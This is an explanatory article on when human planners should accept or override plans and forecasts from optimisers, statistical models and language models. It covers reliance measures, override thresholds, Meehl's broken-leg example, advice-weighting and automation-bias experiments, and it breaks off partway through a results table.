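# How human planners decide when to rely on model-driven plans and when to override them

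## Model-driven plans and the choice to accept or override them

A model-driven plan is a proposed course of action, or the forecast behind it, that a computer model has produced. The model may be an optimiser that searches for the cheapest crew schedule, a statistical model of past sales, an expert system that applies specialists' rules, or a language model. Planners in airlines, retail, logistics and many other fields now start from a model's output and make the final decision to accept it, adjust part of it or reject it. Changing or replacing the model's proposal is an override, and adjusting part of it is a partial override.

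A demand planner at a retailer decides how much stock to order. Suppose the system forecasts sales of 1,000 bottles of a shampoo next week, and the planner knows that the marketing department has agreed a promotion for that week. She should raise the forecast only if the model hasn't already counted the promotion, but the forecast is 1,000 in both cases and the screen may not show which one applies. If marketing entered the promotion in the calendar that feeds the model, the forecast already includes the extra sales, and raising it would count them twice. If marketing agreed the promotion only by phone on Friday, she has private information, meaning something relevant that she knows and the model does not use.

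### What a planning model contains

The model that produces the number has several parts, and each can be wrong in its own way. The goal is usually a quantity to maximize or minimize, such as the combined cost of unsold stock and missed sales. It goes wrong when it omits something important. If it leaves out the harm of letting down an important customer, for example, the model will produce plans that let that customer down whenever doing so saves money. Constraints are the limits a plan must respect, such as warehouse space or drivers' hours. They go out of date, and some are habits that a manager would waive if asked.

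Errors in the data are harder to notice. Sales records show what people bought, not what they wanted, so a week when the shelf was empty looks like a week without demand. The forecast then predicts the future from the data, assuming that it will resemble the past in whatever respects the model's builders chose. That assumption fails if a rival shop nearby closes. The last part is the search method, which looks for a good plan given everything else. Large scheduling problems have too many possible plans for a computer to try them all, so many optimisers use shortcuts that find a good plan but may miss the best one.

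Some of these faults are easier to find than others. Planners will see that a forecast was bad when next week's sales come in, but they can miss a bad goal for years because every plan scores well against that goal.

Engineers call the resulting weakness brittleness, meaning that a model performs well in the situations its designers provided for and fails badly outside them. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) traces brittleness in both optimisers and expert systems to incomplete models of the world and fallible problem-solving methods. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) describes the usual remedy, which is to keep a person "in the loop" as a safety valve. This job is demanding because the person has to catch cases that the designers failed to foresee and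 that nobody could have listed for her in advance.

### Four outcomes and two error rates

If a plan is either sound or faulty, and the planner either accepts or overrides it, appropriate reliance means accepting the sound plans and overriding the faulty ones, case by case. Accepting a faulty plan is overreliance, and rejecting or changing a sound one is underreliance. The rate of overreliance is the share of faulty plans that she accepts, and the rate of underreliance is the share of sound plans that she overrides.

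The invented counts below show three planners who each receive the same 100 plans, 80 of them sound and 20 faulty.

| | Planner A | Planner B | Planner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts sound plan | 80 | 70 | 64 |
| Overrides sound plan | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| Accepts faulty plan | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| Overrides faulty plan | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Overall acceptance rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Overreliance rate | 0% | 50% | 80% |
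| Underreliance rate | 0% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Right decisions | 100 | 80 | 68 |

All three planners accept 80% of the model's plans, so a manager who tracks only the acceptance rate cannot tell them apart. Planner A makes the right decision every time. Planner C accepts 80% of plans regardless of their quality, and would do better by accepting every plan, which would give 80 right decisions.

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) worked out how accepting a model's recommendations affects the accuracy of yes-or-no decisions. If a share *p* of the recommendations is right and a person accepts a share *a* of them without being able to tell good from bad, the expected share of right decisions is *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*). If the model is right more than half the time, this share rises with *a* and reaches *p* only when the person accepts everything. Someone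 who can tell good recommendations from bad may do better, within limits. When the model is right 70% of the time and a person accepts 70% of its recommendations, between 40% and 100% of the final decisions can be correct. When the model is right 90% of the time, anyone who overrides more than one recommendation in five will be right less often than the model, however well they can tell good recommendations from bad.

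Overriding a model case by case makes sense only if its errors follow a pattern that a person can recognise. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that if the errors are purely random, the best policy is always to follow whichever is right more often, the person or the model.

Real decisions look more like Planner B's or C's than Planner A's. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. A language model, GPT-5.1, gave them advice that was right in exactly 75% of cases. Participants accepted 69.5% of the advice, close to the share that was right, but they accepted about 61% of the wrong advice and rejected about 28% of the right advice. About 64% of their decisions were correct, compared with the 75% they would have got by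 accepting all of the advice.

The experiment also shows that people's accuracy can rise without their getting better at spotting wrong advice. Some participants saw only the overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications, each with an explanation. The second group decided correctly more often (66.9% against 61.8%) because they agreed with the advice more often and most of it was right. They followed right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). The participants were ordinary car buyers, and Mishra and colleagues excluded dealers and appraisers, so the rates themselves may not apply to professional planners.

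### Trust, misuse and disuse

Reliance is a behavior that can result from trust, which is an attitude. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes intention, and intention leads to action if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on. Conversely, Schemmer and colleagues describe a client who distrusts her bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is her best option.

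In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported willingness to rely on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, found signs that people trusted a language model more after it had refined its plan, although they became no better at judging whether its plans were correct. A trust questionnaire therefore cannot replace a count of the four outcomes.

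In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse", and both terms are still widely used for these errors. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its crew failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. Their example of disuse is the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley found that disuse commonly starts with false alarms, which often occur because designers set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the real danger was. They called it "abuse" when managers and designers automate a job without regard for what is left for the person to do.

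The words "misuse" and "disuse" describe a general pattern of behaviour better than a single decision. Planner B misuses the model on ten plans and disuses it on ten others.

### The stages at which automation helps

What a planner can accept or override depends on how much of the work the system does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages that most later research has kept: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. In the shampoo case, software may collect sales figures from the tills, forecast 1,000 units, recommend an order of 850 because 150 bottles are already in the stockroom, and send that order to the supplier.

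Systems can stop at any of these points. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, built three aids for people supervising a space capsule's simulated life-support system. The first only diagnosed the fault. The second also listed the actions needed, and the third carried out those actions itself once the operator had confirmed the diagnosis and the plan.

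The stage at which a planner intervenes also matters. If she disagrees with the forecast and changes only the order, the right number of bottles may arrive, but the forecast of 1,000 stays in the system, and the people who plan deliveries and staffing will keep using it.

### Why "faulty" is harder to define for a plan

In Manzey and colleagues' simulation, the aid's diagnosis was either right or wrong. The capsule could develop nine malfunctions, each with its own symptoms, and an operator could check most diagnoses by opening two to four readings. A planner has no correct answer against which to check an order for 1,000 bottles, and can only judge it better or worse than another quantity, such as 900 or 1,300.

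The outcome does not settle the matter either. Suppose the planner accepts 1,000 and customers ask for 1,300. One week's sales cannot show whether the plan was poor or a sensible bet that lost. A fair judgement must rest on what someone could have known when placing the order. (The next section explains how to use such knowledge to calculate whether to override.) Ordering 1,300 protects the shop against empty shelves but risks 300 unsold bottles. The sales director and the finance director may disagree about that trade because their goals differ, even if they agree on every probability. Judging a decision is even harder in personal and moral advice, where, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) observes, there may be no single correct answer.

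Some plans are faulty by any standard because they break a requirement. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an experiment in which people supervised language-model agents on everyday tasks, the agent chose a travel itinerary that conflicted with the task's requirements, and not everyone noticed. Other plans can only be judged faulty against a threshold. A workable rule is to call a plan faulty if it breaks a constraint, or if its expected result, given the information available at the time, is below what the organisation will accept. Someone has to choose that minimum, and changing it can move a plan to a different row of the table. Under this rule, a plan can be sound even when a better one exists. Noticing the better one is opportunity recognition, which is different from detecting a fault.

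A planner can be right that a model's order quantity is wrong and still replace it with a worse one. For example, a planner who correctly sees that a recommended order of 1,000 is too low can order 3,000 and leave the shop worse off than if they had followed the model. This can't happen in a yes-or-no task, where overriding a wrong answer automatically produces the right one.

### How researchers measure reliance

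*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) remarked that the literature had not defined appropriate reliance well, and researchers still disagree on how to measure reliance.

Measuring reliance depends partly on knowing what the person would have done alone. If a planner and a model both arrive at 1,000, her acceptance doesn't show whether she relied on the model. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to decide first, show them the advice, let them decide again, and count only the cases in which the first decision and the advice differed. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to show the advice from the start, because much real work happens that way and because people may cling to their first answer.

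When advice is numerical, researchers often use the weight of advice, one of the measures that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) surveys. It is the proportion of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person moves, regardless of how good the advice is. A planner who starts at 1,400, sees a forecast of 1,000 and settles on 1,100 has moved 300 of the 400 units, a weight of 0.75.

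Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the case-by-case definition because it can lead to contradictory conclusions about the same experiment. In the used-car data, for example, participants did worse than the advice alone would have, which suggests that they should have followed it more. Yet they accepted 61% of the wrong advice, which suggests that they relied on it far too much.

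Guo and colleagues' solution is to measure losses in payoff. They look at the cases where person and model disagree and calculate three scores:

- *R*, the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees both recommendations and always picks the better bet;
- *R*ᵐ, the score of the same ideal decision-maker if she had to side with the model exactly as often as the real person did;
- *B*, the real person's score.

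The gap *R* − *R*ᵐ is the loss from following the model too often or too seldom. The gap *R*ᵐ − *B* is the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Planner C's losses are all of the second kind, since she accepts exactly as many plans as Planner A but picks them blindly. Measuring losses in payoffs suits plans well, because a mistaken choice between two nearly equal plans then loses almost nothing. However, the framework assumes that the person picks one recommendation or the other, and a planner who changes 1,000 to 1,100 has done neither.

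Experiments still differ widely in how they define appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 that measured it by behaviour, and sorted them by three rival views. Ten looked only at the advice and the final decision, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two asked whether the technology had dominated the person for good or ill. If someone starts with a wrong answer, receives right advice and switches to it, that counts as "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" or "beneficial over-reliance", depending on the view. The review's main text describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, but the formula in its appendix counts only people who were right at first and changed to a wrong answer. Over-reliance rates from different experiments are therefore hard to compare without checking the numerator and denominator of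 each.

Of the 22 studies, 20 tested novices, mostly online crowd workers, and most used tasks with a fixed right answer. Raees and Papangelis note that the output of generative models often can't be checked against such an answer, and that researchers have barely begun to work out how to measure reliance on it.

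## When an override is justified

A planner who doubts a plan rarely knows for certain that it is faulty, so she has to weigh two risks. Let *p* be the probability that the plan is faulty given what she has noticed, *G* the gain from replacing a faulty plan and *L* the loss from replacing a sound one. Compared with accepting the plan, overriding it gains *G* with probability *p* and loses *L* with probability 1 − *p*. On average, then, an override pays when

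*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

Rearranging gives *G*/*L* > (1 − *p*)/*p*, which shows how large the gain must be relative to the loss. If the plan is as likely to be faulty as sound, the gain only has to be larger than the loss. If the chance that it is faulty is one in ten, the gain has to be more than nine times the loss. Solving for *p* instead shows that an override is justified when *p* is above *L*/(*L* + *G*).

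In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) derive the same threshold for a judge deciding whether to grant bail. The judge can err by jailing a defendant who would have caused no trouble or by releasing one who commits a crime or fails to appear. The judge should jail only when the probability of trouble exceeds the loss from needless jailing divided by the sum of the losses from the two errors.

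### How likely a doubtful plan is to be faulty

People tend to misjudge *p* because a planner's sense that something is wrong feels like evidence about this plan alone. The chance that this sense is right also depends on how often the model is wrong in general and how often the planner has the same feeling about sound plans.

Suppose that 5% of a model's plans are faulty, and that the planner flags 60% of the faulty plans and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 plans, 50 are faulty, and she flags 30 of them. She also flags 95 of the 950 sound plans. That makes 125 flagged plans, of which 24% are faulty and 76% are false alarms, so overriding a flagged plan is worthwhile only if *G* is more than about 3.2 times *L*.

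The table changes one number at a time.

| Plans that are faulty | Faulty plans she flags | Sound plans she flags | Probability that a flagged plan is faulty | *G* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 10% | 0.24 | 3.2 × *L* |
| 5% | 100% | 10% | 0.34 | 1.9 × *L* |
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 0.61 | 0.63 × *L* |
| 20% | 60% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.67 × *L* |

Even if the planner caught every faulty plan, *p* would rise only to 0.34. Cutting her false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% would raise it to 0.61, even though she would still miss four in ten faulty plans. When faults are rare, nearly all the plans she reviews are sound, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real finds.

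The planner in the last row is exactly as perceptive as the one in the top row, but her model produces four times as many faulty plans, so she can override it on much weaker grounds. If her employer replaces that model with one that is wrong only 5% of the time, her warnings become less reliable even though her judgment hasn't changed. Overriding on the same grounds as before will then lose money.

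### The gain, the loss and the option of checking

*G* depends on what the planner replaces the plan with. If her replacement is worse than the faulty plan, as with the order for 3,000 bottles, *G* is negative and no value of *p* justifies the override. *L* includes the cost of changing a plan that other people have already started to act on, such as the cost of rebooking a lorry.

She can usually also find out more before deciding, and this is worth most when the choice is close. Suppose *G* is £3,000, *L* is £1,000 and she has flagged the plan, so that *p* is 0.24. Accepting the plan forgoes £720 on average (0.24 × 3,000), and overriding it costs £760 (0.76 × 1,000), so a phone call that settled whether the plan was faulty would be worth up to £720. For a plan she has not flagged, the chance of a fault is only 20 in 875, and the same call is worth about £69.

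A partial override can be better than either a full override or none, depending on how the cost of an error grows with its size. Suppose a promotion would add 400 bottles to a forecast of 1,000, and *p* is the probability that the model hasn't already counted it. If each bottle too many or too few costs the same, the planner should add all 400 when *p* is above one half and none when it is below. If the cost grows with the square of the error, so that one large miss costs far more than several small ones, the best adjustment is *p* times 400, which is 96 bottles when *p* is 0.24 and 240 when it is 0.60. Even a weak suspicion that the model has missed the promotion then justifies a small change.

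All of this assumes that the planner bears only the organisation's gains and losses. McLaughlin and Spiess study what happens when she also suffers a personal penalty, *D*, if she overrides a recommendation and turns out to be wrong. The penalty might come from an audit, a backlash, or people's tendency to give losses more weight when they measure them from a default. It raises her threshold from *L*/(*L* + *G*) to (*L* + *D*)/(*L* + *D* + *G*). If *G* is four times *L*, the organisation wants her to override whenever *p* is above 0.20, which includes the flagged plan at 0.24. If *D* is as large as *L*, her own threshold is 0.33, so she lets the plan through.

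In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, people face a penalty for departing from a recommendation, so they follow recommendations too closely and leave some of their private information unused. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a system should sometimes withhold its recommendation when it is least certain, which removes the penalty. This result is theoretical, and how much it matters in a given firm depends on what happens there to a planner whose override fails.

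### The broken leg

The standard example of a justified override comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared experts' judgement-based predictions with those of a formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg, the observer should ignore the formula, however good its record.

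The formula may still work well in general. Broken legs are so rare that the data behind it may not include one, and a statistical method can't estimate the effect of something that never occurs in its data. The observer doesn't need such data, because she knows that a broken leg makes it hard to get about. She can be almost certain that the prediction is now wrong, so *p* is close to 1.

The case is also easier than most planning because it only requires a yes-or-no answer. A planner who learns of a promotion knows that 1,000 bottles is too few but still has to decide whether to plan for 1,200 or 1,600.

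Meehl's broken-leg example supports overriding a formula, but most of his evidence favours formulas over expert judgement. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the book's tally of 16 to 20 studies that compared experts with formulas. In all but one, the formula did about as well or better. Meehl warned that these studies had defects and that nearly all of them dealt with success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis. His preface to the 1996 edition cites a later count of 136 studies from many fields, in which the experts' informal method was more accurate in no more than 5%.

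### The argument from private information

A planner who overrides because of something she knows is relying on an argument with three premises:

1. I know something that the model does not use.
2. It matters in this case.
3. I can judge how much it matters.

If all three conditions hold, she should change the plan. In the broken-leg example they obviously do, but in ordinary planning each can fail separately.

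**I know something that the model does not use.** This is often true. For example, advisers at Georgia State University learn about students' money troubles and family circumstances in meetings. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about two in three of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on such context, though passing the study's statistical test is necessary but not sufficient to prove that they did. The premise is false when the information has already reached the model another way, such as when marketing has entered the promotion in the calendar.

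Partial overlap between a planner's information and the model's is harder to notice than exact duplication. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that the benefit of AI assistance depends in part on the information it adds to what the person already has. By the same reasoning, the benefit of a person's input depends in part on what it adds to the information the model already has. A common mistake, called correlation neglect, is to treat overlapping pieces of evidence as if they were independent.

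The worked example shows how much damage counting the same evidence twice can do. Before the planner looks at a plan, the odds that it is faulty are 5 to 95. She flags 60% of faulty plans and 10% of sound ones, so her flag multiplies the odds by six, to 30 to 95, which is the probability of 0.24 found earlier. Suppose she flagged the plan because of a call from a sales representative, and an account manager then emails her the same news. If he found it out independently, and his warning is as reliable as hers, she can multiply by six again, which takes the odds to 180 to 95 and *p* to 0.65. If he only heard it from the same representative, she has learned nothing new and *p* is still 0.24. If she multiplied by six again anyway, she would override the plan even if a mistaken override did nearly twice as much harm as a correct one did good.

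**The information matters in this case.** Information can be true and new to the model but still of little use. A study by Sarbin, one of Meehl's sources, followed 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk predicted their first-term grades by putting two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. Experienced counsellors had both numbers, along with further test scores, an eight-page form completed by the student, an interviewer's notes and an interview of their own. The counsellors' predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.35 for men and 0.69 for women, compared with 0.45 and 0.70 for the clerk's. The differences were not significant, so the extra information did not measurably improve the counsellors' accuracy.

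The information also has to matter to the decision. If the supplier sells shampoo only in pallets of 500, good evidence that customers will want another 60 bottles improves the forecast but may not change the best order.

**"I can judge how much it matters."** Sarbin's result may mean that the interviews contained nothing useful, or that the counsellors could not use the information well. Another study in Meehl's book distinguishes between these explanations. Skilled readers of case files rated several specific factors from clients' first interviews, and a crude formula that combined their ratings predicted the clients' later progress, with a correlation of 0.52 in a fresh sample of 47. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the same interviews, their predictions had no validity and did not agree with one another. The readers could identify relevant information but could not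 combine it into a valid prediction.

This suggests dividing the work between the planner's judgement and calculation. The planner is well placed to know that a large promotion is coming, but the number of bottles should be calculated from past promotions wherever records of them exist.

People also tend to give their own information too much weight. In *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon et al., 2026), participants drew coloured balls from an urn and combined what they saw with what a partner had drawn. They gave the partner's draws 41% less weight than their own even when they sat beside the partner and watched the balls come out, so distrust of the partner's report can't explain the gap. The partner was a person, and people may treat a model's information differently. Still, if people give information more weight just because they gathered it themselves, a planner should consider whether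 she is giving the Friday phone call too much weight because she took it.

### Seeing broken legs too often

Someone who accepts all three premises may still doubt that people can be trusted to apply them. Every case has some feature that the formula leaves out, such as a student's nerves in an interview, a customer who sounded keen, or odd weather. A person who looks for an exception will find one, about as often in sound plans as in faulty ones, so noticing it doesn't change *p*, which stays at 5% in the worked example.

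Some of Meehl's evidence supports this worry. In a study of 1,000 parole cases from three Illinois prisons, Burgess compared the predictions of two prison psychiatrists with a simple count of factors for and against each man. The psychiatrists' predictions of success on parole were right 85% and 80% of the time, slightly better than the count's 76%. Their predictions of failure were much less reliable, right only 30% and 51% of the time, against 69% for the count. The comparison is rough, because the psychiatrists could set doubtful cases aside and the count had to classify everyone.

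A study by Melton comes closer to a real override. Fourteen counsellors interviewed 543 new students for up to an hour each and predicted their grades. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three were more accurate, but not significantly. When counsellors knew the equation's prediction before making their own, they tended to be less accurate than the equation alone, although this result was only of borderline significance. The counsellors were graduate students in psychology and education, so whether experienced planners in companies do better has to be tested with field data.

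The objection justifies a high standard for overriding, but not a ban. Someone who never overrides will still predict that the man with the broken leg will go to the cinema. In the worked example, acting on every flag gains 30*G* and loses 95*L* over 1,000 plans. That policy is bad if a fault does twice as much harm as a false alarm, but good if it does five times as much.

A planner can check whether the objection applies to her by counting, because *p* can't be higher than the share of plans that are faulty divided by the share that she flags. If 5% of plans are faulty and she finds a reason to override 30% of them, at least five of every six overrides replace a sound plan, even if she catches every fault. Overriding at that rate is worthwhile only if *G* is more than five times *L*. Broken legs are rare, so a planner who sees one in almost a third of plans is probably misidentifying many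 of them.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

A planner may accept that the model is better than she is on average. Philosophers have argued at length about what a person should do with her own reasons once she knows that someone else is a better judge of the question.

Zagzebski (2012), in *Epistemic Authority*, holds that an authority's view should replace a person's own reasons for belief. She adapts the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, in which a legitimate order replaces a person's own reasons for acting. In her version, which philosophers call preemption, the fact that an authority believes something is a reason that "replaces my other reasons" and "is not simply added to them". This reason doesn't depend on what the authority believes. If the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had the same reason to believe the opposite. Someone is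 an authority for me if I conscientiously judge that believing as they do makes me more likely to end up with beliefs that survive my reflection.

The case for letting the model pre-empt the planner's judgment is strongest when the model is much better than the planner. If the model is better at turning sales history into forecasts, any weight the planner gives to her own reading of that history moves the result towards the worse forecaster's. Raz argues that people get the benefit of expert advice in general only if they let it pre-empt their own assessment of the evidence. This fits Melton's finding that counsellors who were poor predictors did as well as the good ones once they were allowed to use the equation's table.

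On the rival view, known as total evidence, the authority's opinion is one more piece of evidence, perhaps a very weighty one, to weigh with everything else the person knows. Jennifer Lackey endorsed this view in 2018, though she argues in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) that, as a general policy, people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with the authority's.

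Critics of preemption describe a doctor whose advice has always been sensible but who one day prescribes 4,000 pills a day. They argue that a patient who had set aside her own reasons would have no grounds to object. Defenders reply that she can still stop treating the doctor as an authority for reasons that require no medical knowledge, such as other doctors' disagreement. A planner faces the same issue when a model forecasts 100,000 bottles for one shop. She rejects the order on either view. On the total-evidence view, her knowledge of the shop outweighs the forecast. Under preemption, she uses that knowledge, or the fact that the number exceeds the supplier's whole output, to conclude that the model is no longer an authority.

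*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) raises a less dramatic difficulty, which arises when the person and the authority already hold the same belief, perhaps even for the same reasons. It seems odd that she should then discard her own reasons. She would also lose information about how likely the model is to be right. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question and the planner 70%, with independent errors and both answers equally likely beforehand. The model is then right about 95% of the time when they agree and about 79% of the time when they disagree.

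She should side with the model in both situations, so the two philosophical views lead to the same choice, but they differ over how confident she should be. On the total-evidence view, a disagreement raises the chance of a wrong answer from about 5% to about 21%, which may well justify a phone call. A planner who had replaced her own reasons would put the chance at 10% every time and not know which cases to check.

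Under preemption, therefore, a planner whose model forecasts better than she does should accept its forecast in ordinary weeks, without averaging it with a hunch, and save her judgement for deciding whether the model is good at this kind of case. The weakness of this approach is that a brittle model fails in unusual cases, and its average record won't show that. The total-evidence view lets her use the broken leg directly, but it requires her to weigh evidence well, and results from the urn experiment and Melton's counsellors suggest that people don't. Rejecting preemption doesn't free her to ignore the model, either. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) examines what duties people who reject preemption still have towards those who know better.

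Lackey's rejection of a single policy suggests a workable compromise. When a planner's reasons concern facts that the model has also used, such as last month's sales, she has little to add and should let the model's analysis replace hers. But the analysis can't replace her reasons about facts it leaves out, such as the promotion agreed by phone, so she should adjust the forecast to account for them.

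### Mixing two forecasts at a fixed weight

According to *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026), people make their own forecast, look at the algorithm's, and settle on a weighted average of the two. The weight stays much the same from case to case, whether or not they know something valuable that the algorithm doesn't. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong call this naïve advice-weighting.

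Some algebra shows why no fixed weight can be right. Let *M* be the model's forecast from the shared facts, *H* the planner's own forecast from those same facts, and *E* the effect of her private information. If the model handles the shared facts better than she does, the best forecast is roughly *M* + *E*. Her own complete forecast is *H* + *E*. If she gives the model a weight of *w* and herself the rest, she ends up at

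*w* × *M* + (1 − *w*) × (*H* + *E*) = *M* + (1 − *w*) × *E* + (1 − *w*) × (*H* − *M*)

The planner has included only part of the effect of her private information, and she has also brought in part of her own error about ordinary sales. The more she trusts the model, the less of that error she brings in, but the useful correction shrinks by the same proportion.

In the shampoo case, suppose the model forecasts 1,000 bottles, which is right for an ordinary week. Without the model, the planner would forecast 900. A promotion that the model doesn't account for adds 400 bottles, so in a promotion week she would forecast 1,300, while the best forecast is 1,400.

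| Weight on the model | Her forecast in an ordinary week (best: 1,000) | Her forecast in a promotion week (best: 1,400) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 920 | 1,240 |
| 0.5 | 950 | 1,150 |
| 0.8 | 980 | 1,060 |

A planner who gives the model the same weight in both weeks, whatever that weight is, relies on it too much in the promotion week and too little in the ordinary one. This differs from a general distrust of algorithms, because she can make both mistakes even if her trust is right on average. It also limits what the weight of advice, which measures how far people move towards a recommendation, can show about good judgement, since a weight of 0.5 is too high in the promotion week and too low in the ordinary one.

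Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tested the idea in an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. When participants combined these predictions with their own, they did use too constant a weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

A second experiment tested what the researchers call feature transparency, which means showing people which facts the algorithm uses, even if how it combines them stays hidden. This cut prediction error by 25%. It helps with what planners most often have to guess, which is whether the model already has the information. The shampoo planner needs to see whether this week's promotion is among her forecasting system's inputs, but she doesn't need to understand how the system works.

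In a third experiment, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tried to move people away from averaging by having them use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. Error fell by 34%. This approach steers people towards *M* + *E*. The planner starts from 1,000 and estimates only what the promotion will add, without adjusting for her own opinion of ordinary shampoo sales.

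## Automation bias and complacency

A planner can add a missing promotion to a forecast only if she notices it is missing. People who work with automated advice often overlook such problems even when the evidence is easy to access. Researchers attribute this to complacency and automation bias.

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Automation bias means letting automated advice replace a proper weighing of the other information available. A planner who approves an important order without reading it is complacent even if the order turns out to be right. A planner who reads every relevant screen is not complacent, but she shows automation bias if she then places the recommended order because she gives the recommendation more weight than everything she has just read.

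Automation bias and complacency overlap when someone accepts wrong advice without checking it, and some writers merge them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system and treats reduced vigilance as part of it. The distinction is still useful because telling planners to check more may help those who are complacent but not those who already check everything.

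The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who described automation bias in 1996, distinguished errors of commission from errors of omission. A commission error is following automated advice that is wrong. The planner makes one if she orders the recommended 1,000 bottles while an email in her inbox confirms a promotion that the forecast leaves out. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not report it. The planner makes one if she relies on a list each morning of products that are running low and doesn't check the sales figures, which show that the shop has sold no shampoo for two days. Shampoo isn't on the list because someone recorded a delivery as received when it never reached the shop.

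### Attention as the common cause

Researchers first studied complacency mainly in people who monitored automatic processes, and automation bias in people who used decision aids. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews both sets of studies and argues that the two phenomena overlap and that attention plays the central role in each.

A person who has more to do than she can attend to takes attention away from whatever seems safest to leave alone, such as a system that has worked well so far. If nothing goes wrong, she has saved time, so the habit grows stronger. Manzey and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop in which correct advice raises trust, and trust reduces checking. A failure lowers trust and increases checking, and they expected one failure to have more effect than one success.

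Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Kahn and colleagues quote an email that shows this happening to Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who knew the company's Autopilot driving system well. When he tested it in 2016, he grew so comfortable with it that he missed his exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

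According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as novices. They also say that simple practice doesn't cure complacency, that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, and that the bias can affect teams as well as individuals. If they are right about teams, having a second planner sign an order may add little protection when both planners start from the same recommendation.

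### The space-capsule experiments

The most detailed evidence comes from the simulated life-support system that Manzey and colleagues built. When an alarm signaled a failure, the operator had to identify the fault and send the right repair order. Meanwhile, she had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared. Each instrument reading stayed hidden until she clicked on it and then showed for ten seconds, so the researchers could see what she had checked before accepting a diagnosis.

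In the first experiment, 56 engineering students trained for a day and passed a test on the faults. They then worked in four groups of 14, one with no aid and the others each with one of the three aids described earlier. The most automated aid carried out the repair itself once the student approved. The researchers told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly, then misdiagnosed the next one.

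While the advice was right, students with an aid diagnosed about 100% of faults correctly, compared with 91% for those without one. Those with the most automated aid were also the fastest, sending the right repair order in 21 seconds, compared with about 28 seconds for the other two aided groups. When the advice was wrong, 18 of the 42 aided students followed it. The fault was not hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid got it right.

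The students kept checking the aid while it was right, opening 93.5% of the readings needed to confirm its diagnoses, and this share did not fall with time. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The main difference was that students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent as long on each reading as they had when everything was in order.

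Manzey and colleagues designed the second experiment to find out what these students had been thinking. They gave 88 students the most automated aid and varied its record. Half saw it make a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Within each half, some then saw five correct diagnoses and others saw twenty, and all saw a wrong one at the end. As soon as a student accepted or rejected that last diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown.

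| Earlier experience of the aid | Followed the last, wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| No failure, 5 correct diagnoses | 6 of 22 |
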